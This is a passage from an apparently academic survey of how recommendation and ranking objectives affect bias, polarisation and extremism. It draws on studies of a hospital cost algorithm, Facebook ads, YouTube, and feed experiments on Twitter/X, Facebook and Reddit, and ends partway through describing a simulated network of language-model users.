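American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The hospitals want to help the patients who need it most and to avoid expensive emergencies later. Many use an algorithm to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind.

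The algorithm's objective was to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for need, because sick people usually cost more to treat. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients.

Obermeyer and his colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At any given score, the black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, set at the top 3% of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. For a given level of illness, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore treated lower spending as a sign of better health. The researchers estimated that black patients made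 up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% if the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race.

They then trained new versions on the same data, changing only what the algorithm predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when it predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

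This case changes the objective more cleanly than any other in this section. With the same data and declared aim, a different prediction target nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group, without requiring anyone to become less prejudiced. But the researchers measured who would be selected and did not follow those patients to see whether they became healthier. The difference in spending also existed before the algorithm, which carried that inequality into a new decision.

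Intentions still had some influence, because someone had to look for the bias and want to remove it. Cost was a crude proxy for need, but it was also something hospitals and insurers wanted to reduce. A developer who cared only about savings could have kept the old target and said it was working.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. The algorithm that Obermeyer and his colleagues studied used age and sex, so this search should find it, but a hospital that looked only for tools using race would miss it.

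### A job advertisement meant for everyone

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran it in 191 countries and made it available to both men and women. As the advertisers, they intended it to be neutral.

Facebook sells each opportunity to show an advertisement in an auction, and its system optimises the value advertisers get for their budgets. Over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement in this case, and the gap was widest among people in their prime working years. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the difference. The gap was also no larger in countries with less equality between the sexes.

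Lambrecht and Tucker found that the explanation was price. Other advertisers, such as shops, pay more to reach women, especially younger ones. Suppose it costs $5 to show an advertisement to a thousand men and $6 to show it to a thousand women. A program designed to get as many views as possible for $60 will buy 12,000 views by men and none by women. In real auctions the split is less extreme because prices change from moment to moment, but the program still tends to buy more views by men. The researchers found similar patterns on other advertising platforms.

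They did not change the auction's objective, so their study does not show what would have happened if they had. Price also only partly explains who sees job advertisements in general. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements for different jobs with the same budgets and target audience. Those for lumber work reached an audience about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one about 85% female. All the advertisements faced the same competition for women's attention, so the difference probably came from Facebook's predictions about who would respond.

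In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to adjust its delivery of housing advertisements so that the people who saw each one would better match those eligible to see it. It later extended the system to job and credit advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that this reduced the mismatch but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Adding a term to the objective thus reduced an imbalance that the advertisers' neutral intentions had not prevented. Because Meta acted under legal pressure, the change is not evidence that its managers had come to care more about fairness.

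### YouTube's successive metrics

YouTube's managers have consistently said that they want to help people find videos they value, but they have changed how they measure value more than once. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20% when the company switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. He thought the switch was worthwhile despite the drop.

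John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018) describes how YouTube's managers, after adopting watch time as their new measure, set a target of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, ten times the starting level, and reached it that October. But an hour of viewing added the same amount to watch time whether the viewer was glad to have stayed or had been unable to stop.

YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counted time as "valued" only if the viewer gave four or five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers it did not ask. In 2019 it began using the judgements of paid evaluators to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. By the end of that year, YouTube said, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%.

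YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time is good evidence that a new objective changes what people watch even when the stated intention stays the same. The move to surveys is harder to judge. The 70% fall came from a rule about one kind of video, and YouTube has published no experiment that separates the effect of the survey ratings from that of its other changes.

Outside studies came too late to compare the feed before and after the changes. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels was by a small group of people who already held resentful views and often subscribed to those channels. This may mean that the changes had worked, or that recommendations had never been the main route to such videos.

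Viewers' stated wishes may also have had little effect on what YouTube recommended. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation compared volunteers who used YouTube's feedback buttons with others whose clicks on a similar button sent no feedback to YouTube. Pressing "dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations, and telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented about 43%.

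## Testing the effect of the objective by experiment

Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, so outsiders could not compare users who had the new ranking with similar users who kept the old one. Researchers have since made such comparisons by changing some volunteers' feeds and leaving others' alone. Several teams did this without the platform's help, using a browser extension, a small program that can rearrange a web page before the user sees it. These experiments are the closest tests so far of whether an objective has effects of its own, because the ranking changed while the company's staff, their intentions and the business model stayed the same.

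Some experiments remove the engagement objective, usually by giving people a chronological feed. Others add to the objective, or replace it by ranking posts on something else, such as what users say they want. A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it gives the most space to the accounts that post most often and lacks much of a platform's screening for low-quality posts. So even if a few months of a chronological feed change nothing, a different objective might still do some good.

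### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and five colleagues, reports a February 2023 experiment comparing three ways of choosing tweets. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

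The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD). On a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 SD would move the average tweet from the middle of the chronological feed to above 59% of its tweets.

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
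| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose to those in the chronological feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that its ranking kept people on the site longer. So for politics, what held people's attention differed from their *stated preferences* (what they said they wanted when asked).

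Milli and colleagues next built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

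Asking people what they want can therefore reinforce their loyalty to their own group, at least in politics. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially and readers did not see more from their own side. The researchers had to choose civility as a goal, because users' answers alone did not produce it.

The pool had only about 20 tweets, and Twitter's ranking had already chosen half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants reported their feelings in a survey straight after reading each tweet. This is good evidence about what the ranking selected and how people reacted at that moment, but the reactions may have faded within the hour.

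### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Meta and academics ran several experiments with Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. In one, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some consenting users got a chronological feed for three months while others kept the normal ranking. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

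None of this significantly changed disagreement over issues, knowledge of politics, or *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Two further experiments kept Facebook's ranking but limited which posts it could show. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This reduction had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation. In the other experiment, researchers hid all reshared posts. Polarisation also did not change, although Facebook's staff had mainly blamed the weight given to reshares for the problems after 2018.

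The same collaboration published another study in July 2026. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that most users in the study saw few falsehoods and that removing untrustworthy sources did not measurably change anyone's beliefs. Its author, who studies misinformation, warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves of blame.

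Michael Wagner, an academic whom the project asked to judge its rigour, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked" but said that Meta had "set the agenda". The researchers acknowledged that three months may be too short and that results may differ in other countries. They also noted that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking for engagement.

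### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the change reduced misinformation in the feeds of the control group, the people not switched to the chronological feed. The chronological feed therefore looked worse than it would have beside Facebook's usual ranking. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, said in a University College Dublin statement that the original paper made the standard algorithm seem good at stopping misinformation, "which is questionable".

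*Science* published the criticism with a reply from the original authors. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the change publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed it widely.

This criticism mainly weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources, since the emergency measures may explain part of that difference. It weakens the finding about polarisation less, because Bagchi and his colleagues measured what people saw, not what they thought. Still, for part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with a ranking that Facebook had made safer than usual, and the ordinary ranking could have had a larger effect. The critics also noted that a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its algorithm to look better.

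### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Meta's experiment took people off a ranking they were used to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the change in both directions. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Before the experiment, 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed.

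People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

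Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. This half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Affective polarisation did not change significantly in either direction.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and so still sees much of what the algorithm introduced. This could also explain why chronological feeds had no political effect on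 Facebook and Instagram, where people had built their networks under a ranked feed.

But people who chose a chronological feed were older and better educated on average than those who didn't, and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but could not adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The finding about followed accounts also comes from only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed.

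The experiment tested everything in X's ranking algorithm together, so it shows that the algorithm caused the conservative shift but not that the engagement objective was responsible. The shift could also have come from some other rule, including one that X's owner wanted.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) kept X's ranking and added a rule about hostile posts. A browser extension sent posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight features, such as support for political violence, hatred of the other party and opposition to working with it. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

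The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer before the 2024 US election, with 1,256 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. One moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added hostile posts that fitted the reader's politics. Each lasted ten days, with the feed unchanged for the first three. Participants rated their feelings about the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

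People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group, while those who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of growth in American polarisation. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but there was no significant difference in emotions by the day after the experiment.

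The margins of error were wide, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two experiments had different participants and gave opposite results, as predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. The effects were not proportional to the change in hostile posts, which one experiment cut by 91% and the other raised by only 23%. Either adding a few hostile posts matters as much as removing many, or the estimates are too rough to tell.

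Piccardi and his colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reposted. This suggests that X could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement. It also makes it less clear why ranking by engagement would promote hostile posts at all. In their data, people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. If that is generally true, ranking by engagement increases hostility mainly by showing people more politics. But in their audit, Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, which suggests otherwise.

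### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Ten days is too short to know whether people would get used to a new ranking or leave. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives for six months on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for rankings that might improve relations between political opponents, took three of the entries, and added two of their own:

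- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, personal experience, common ground, compassion, respect or curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down those that contained insults, threats, stereotypes, moral outrage and the like.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
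- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model rated as valuable to both Republicans and Democrats.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The ranking that penalised toxic posts had a formula like those that platforms use, but with no predictions about what the user would do:

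score = average of the six good qualities − ½ × average of the manipulative ones − ½ × average of the abusive ones

Suppose a photograph of a heron with a friendly caption scores 0.25 for good qualities and 0 for bad ones. In another post, a cyclist describes how a driver injured his sister and calls all drivers scum. His post scores 0.30 for good qualities, because it is personal and compassionate, but loses 0.45 for bad ones. Uprank Bridging has no penalties, so it puts the cyclist's post first. The version with penalties puts the heron first, by 0.25 to −0.15.

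Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five rankings or to unchanged feeds. Their analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, of whom 2,729 had unchanged feeds. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant results, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large less than 5% of the time.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
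|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

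Affective polarisation fell slightly under every ranking, by 0.027 SD overall. This measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 points and narrowed by 1.5, although this change was just short of significance at the 5% level. People became a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself.

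The polarisation result could still be luck. The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test. But all five estimates had the same sign, and the researchers had said in advance that they would combine the rankings. People's general trust in others also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly.

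The increase in time on X is surprising if X tunes its ranking to keep people there. The researchers conclude that a platform can sometimes do good without losing business. But the size of the increase is uncertain. The time figures published for all five rankings are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two bridging rankings combined. A simple average of the five would be a rise of 0.13 minutes on X and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, so the headline figures may describe only the two bridging rankings. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth of the average, so a platform that wanted less hostility without losing users would have to choose its ranking carefully.

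People reported whether they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Overall, their reported experiences got slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both rankings added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. Add News had the largest effect on polarisation and the worst effect on experiences. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation by about as much without significantly worsening people's experiences.

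Add News also shows that a ranking's effects can differ from its designers' hopes. Its designers mainly wanted people to be better informed, but participants became no better at telling real news headlines from false ones. The other four rankings were meant to reduce polarisation, and only one did so significantly.

The experiment may understate what a new objective could do. It changed feeds only on desktop computers, though most people use social media mainly on their phones. The new rankings also started with posts that the platform had already selected, usually about 50 at a time, so the engagement objective still determined much of what people could see. The results also call for caution because only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that people dropped out more often under the new rankings.

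### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Platform | Length | Attitudes towards political opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off | X | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | X | 7 days after a 3-day baseline | 2.1 degrees warmer |
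| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Facebook, X, Reddit | 6 months | Polarisation 0.027 SD lower |

The platforms carry different amounts of political content. Posts with links to political news made up about 4% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, according to Iyer. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 32% of the posts participants saw on X concerned politics or social issues, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw very few such posts. The measures differ, but a new ranking has less political material to reorder if most of the feed is non-political, such as family photographs.

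That can't be the whole explanation, because switching X's algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation either. The type of change seems to matter more. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. It also keeps every hostile post from accounts the user follows. Piccardi and his colleagues targeted only the posts they suspected of causing hostility, and removed nearly all of them from the part of the feed people usually read.

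The outcomes differ too. People may form an opinion about a current criminal case or a foreign leader within weeks, but they have often supported the same party for decades. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as a reason their participants changed their views on the news but not on the parties. This stability may also explain why single tweets made people feel worse about the other side in Milli's audit, while seven weeks of X's algorithm had no such effect. People might react to each tweet and then return to their usual feelings.

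Imprecise estimates may explain some of the disagreement. The figures from Gauthier and his colleagues imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD for the effect of switching the algorithm on, so the researchers could easily have missed a change of 0.027 SD, the size that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found. The 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment and the 1.5 points in the Challenge also measure different things. The first is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the second is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, which narrowed partly because people liked their own party less.

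### How large the effect is

The engagement objective clearly changes what people see. Compared with a chronological feed, it raised hostility in the political posts shown on Twitter by about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), and anger by more. Its effects on readers are smaller. Their immediate reactions changed by about 0.1 to 0.3 SD, and seven weeks of using X's whole algorithm shifted opinions on current events by 0.12 SD among people who were new to it.

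The evidence supports an effect on lasting hostility between parties of between zero and about 2 points out of 100. The fall of 0.027 SD in the Challenge would make the average person less hostile than just over 51% of the population, instead of 50%. A change that small could still matter across a whole country, and a platform can apply a ranking to all its users indefinitely. One-off attempts such as a guided conversation reduce polarisation more, by an average of 5.4 points in a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but it is unclear how long these effects last.

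This evidence supports the weak form of the causal claim, that changing only the objective would have noticeable effects. It does not support the claim that engagement ranking causes most of the hostility between American parties, at least through what each person sees in their own feed, because the new rankings in the Challenge left more than 95% of the gap in place.

### When everyone's feed changes

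These experiments changed only a small fraction of feeds and left hundreds of millions of others the same. They therefore could not measure *equilibrium effects*, the changes that appear only once everyone, including the people who write the posts, has adapted to a new rule.

An experiment that changes the feeds of a small fraction of readers does not show how publishers would respond if everyone's feed changed. If a page that mocks cyclists has a million readers and an experiment hides its posts from 100 of them, the page loses 0.01% of its audience and its owner will not notice. If the platform hid the posts from everyone, the owner would have to write something else or find another audience. Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had become more negative because of the 2018 ranking, but a small experiment would give them no reason to change back.

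As Narayanan pointed out, comparing two groups also misses any effect that both share. If engagement ranking had widened the gap between the parties by 6 points, 1 through what people see in their own feeds and 5 by making politicians and journalists more hostile everywhere, giving some participants a new ranking would remove only the 1 point for them. Both groups would still hear the same politicians on television, so the experiment would measure an effect of 1 point.

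The chronological feed in these comparisons is also partly a product of the objective it is supposed to leave out. As Milli and colleagues note, people may already write the kind of post that the engagement ranking rewards, and the ranking has influenced whom everyone follows.

Running an experiment for longer doesn't solve this. Stray and colleagues write that their six-month experiment "likely captured equilibrium effects", but they mean that users had time to get used to their new feeds. They say their design can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's ranking. They expect the benefits would then be larger, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive.

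The benefits could also be smaller, since people might learn to exploit the new score just as publishers learned to attract comments. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that score when they found it mostly measured comment length. A platform that used it would have given people a reason to write longer comments, nuanced or not.

To measure these effects, a platform could randomly choose whole countries or regions to get a new ranking first, so that the ranking would affect local politicians and publishers as well as their readers. Facebook has already used different rankings in different countries, but it chose those countries for business reasons. Outside researchers can't run such a test with a browser extension, because they would have to persuade nearly everyone in a country to install it.

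## Checking for other causes: users, content producers and competition

The new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge left most of the hostility between America's parties in place. Some of it may come from equilibrium effects of engagement ranking, but much of it probably has other causes. Users may seek out divisive content, creators may supply it however platforms rank it, and people may spread it by choosing whom to follow. Competition may also force companies to pursue engagement whatever their managers prefer.

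If the effect persists when the objective changes, the case for another cause is stronger. That case is weaker if the objective helped to create the other cause, for example because optimising for it led people to want what they now seek out.

### How callers changed the telephone

American telephone companies spent decades trying to stop their customers from chatting. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who wrote the history *America Calling*, said in WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that the companies printed notices in directories telling people to keep calls practical and short. Many early managers had come from the telegraph business. One manager surveyed calls in 1909 and found that 30% were "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016).

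AT&T, the dominant telephone company, changed its mind about discouraging social calls in the 1920s. Cars were spreading much faster than telephones, partly because people used them for fun, and new leaders from marketing and journalism had replaced those from the telegraph business. One of the new leaders told a private conference that discouraging social calls was like a car industry telling customers not to drive on Sundays. Fischer (1990), in *Gardez le contact!*, concluded that "the consumers alone were responsible" for the change.

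Callers discovered the telephone's social use, but telephone companies later promoted it, in some places well before the 1920s, so users were not the only cause. In 1911, a Californian firm advertised its service as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives.

The telephone is a good counterexample to the idea that designers' intentions determine how people use a technology. It also shows that it is hard to forecast effects from a commercial aim. AT&T wanted to make money throughout, but its managers first saw chatting as a hindrance and later as a source of income. Someone who knew only that AT&T wanted revenue could not have predicted which view its managers would come to hold.

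Those who blame the objective can reply that AT&T, like the makers of typewriters, had little control over what its customers did with the product. It would have had far more influence on how people came to use the telephone if it had connected each caller to whichever acquaintance would keep them talking longest, much as a feed's engineers can select posts to keep each user scrolling.

### The social construction of technology

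Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) developed a general theory of how users and other groups shape technologies in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They argued that different groups can see the same object as different things, which they called *interpretative flexibility*. Their example was the penny-farthing, a bicycle with a huge front wheel. Athletic young men saw a "macho machine", and makers built them versions with even higher wheels. Others saw an "unsafe machine" that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone, so makers lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back for them.

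In this theory, a design settles when the groups that matter stop disagreeing about it, which is called *closure*. Closure can happen because people redefine the problem. *The Social Construction*, a set of University of Missouri–St. Louis lecture notes on the theory, gives the example of the air-filled tyre. Dunlop thought it was the best solution to vibration, but few people liked it. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, but they came to favour the tyre because it was faster.

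The theory is a useful corrective to accounts that consider only a company's plan and its effects. But Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, call the theory "agency-centered" and argue that it needs an account of the social structures within which groups act. On a social network, those structures give groups very unequal power. The company can change a weight overnight, and advertisers can withdraw their money. A cyclist who wanted a safer machine could buy one from another maker, but people who want a calmer feed have to persuade the company that runs it or leave the network their friends use.

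### Demand for extremist videos on YouTube

YouTube offers a more direct test of what users contribute, because researchers can compare what it recommends with what people watch. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube's recommendations might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips (2020) instead analysed far-right YouTube in terms of supply and demand. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* takes up this idea in its suggestions for future research. If enough viewers already want such videos and creators are willing to make them, an audience can form without much help from the recommendations.

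*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, a browsing study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, is evidence that user demand is important. The study used lists compiled by experts to identify extremist channels, such as those run by white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Between July and December 2020, 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched an extremist one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

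Many participants had answered questions in 2018 about their attitudes to women and black people. Those whose answers were more hostile to women tended to watch more alternative videos two years later. Chen and colleagues estimate that an otherwise typical person with the lowest hostility score would watch 0.4 minutes of these videos a week, compared with 383 minutes for someone with the highest score.

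They also looked for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead someone to more extreme videos than they would otherwise have found. They started with every case in which a participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, and then added stricter conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
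| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Rabbit holes were rare by this definition, although 3% of American adults is still millions of people. The definition is strict. The last two rows leave out subscribers who follow recommendations, even though these may lead them to watch more extremist videos than they would have found alone. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

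### What viewers would have watched anyway

A record of what people watched can't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this problem with automated accounts, or bots. They drew 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.

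On average, the three bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person, which suggests that the recommendations were not more extreme than the viewers' own choices. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos.

In a further test, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebars after 30 to 40 of the centrist's videos, but a few still appeared on their homepages after 90. A viewer who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore get rid of most of them fairly quickly, though it takes some resolve to watch only other videos for that long.

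Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences mostly determine what people watch on YouTube. Their results are good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not push far-right viewers further than they were already going, but weaker evidence about how those people became far-right viewers. Suppose a man who watched fitness videos in 2017 followed a recommendation to an anti-feminist channel, liked it and subscribed. By 2022 he might open its videos without prompting. The bot study would count his viewing as his own preference, and the browsing study would have counted him as a subscriber. Even the 2018 attitude survey would have reached him only after he followed the recommendation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) likewise allows that algorithms may cause people's first exposure to such content even if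 demand explains much of what they watch later.

Both studies also took place after YouTube's 2019 change to its recommendations. If that change is why the recommendations now make what extreme viewers see more moderate, the bot study supports the view that ranking matters. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept this possibility, but they can't test it without recreating YouTube as it was before the change.

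Studies that look only at recommendations have reached less reassuring conclusions. In the systematic review, six of the seven studies of extremist content implicated YouTube's recommendations. But most of the studies it covered ignored personalisation, so they may describe feeds that few users see. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used fake accounts with political histories and scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As the accounts followed successive recommendations, the average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for accounts on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 for those on the left. YouTube kept recommending partisan videos to these accounts, but the videos became hardly more extreme.

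### What creators supply

Removing a supplier does not necessarily remove the demand. After Parler, a right-wing social network, shut down, its users replaced its conspiratorial content with similar material from elsewhere on the web, according to a study cited by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. In the browsing study, about half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube. That share was only slightly higher than for ordinary videos, but it shows that creators do not depend entirely on YouTube's recommendations to find an audience.

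Creators decide what to make, but the ranking affects which choices succeed. BuzzFeed and the political parties that complained to Facebook said they had changed their output, or felt pressure to, because of the 2018 formula. If many creators do the same, viewers will develop their tastes from a supply that the ranking has already altered. The YouTube studies can't detect this, because every participant and every bot chose from the same supply.

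An extremist who would make the same videos for no money and a small audience is a better example of an independent cause. A ranking could make such videos harder to find, but it would not be the reason they exist.

### Simulated networks

Social networks might also become divided because of how people connect. People tend to follow those who resemble them, and they discover new accounts through what those people repost. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explored this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by building a platform with 500 simulated users.

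Each simulated user had a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey, including age, income, religion and party. A language model wrote a biography for each user and made the user's decisions. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers.

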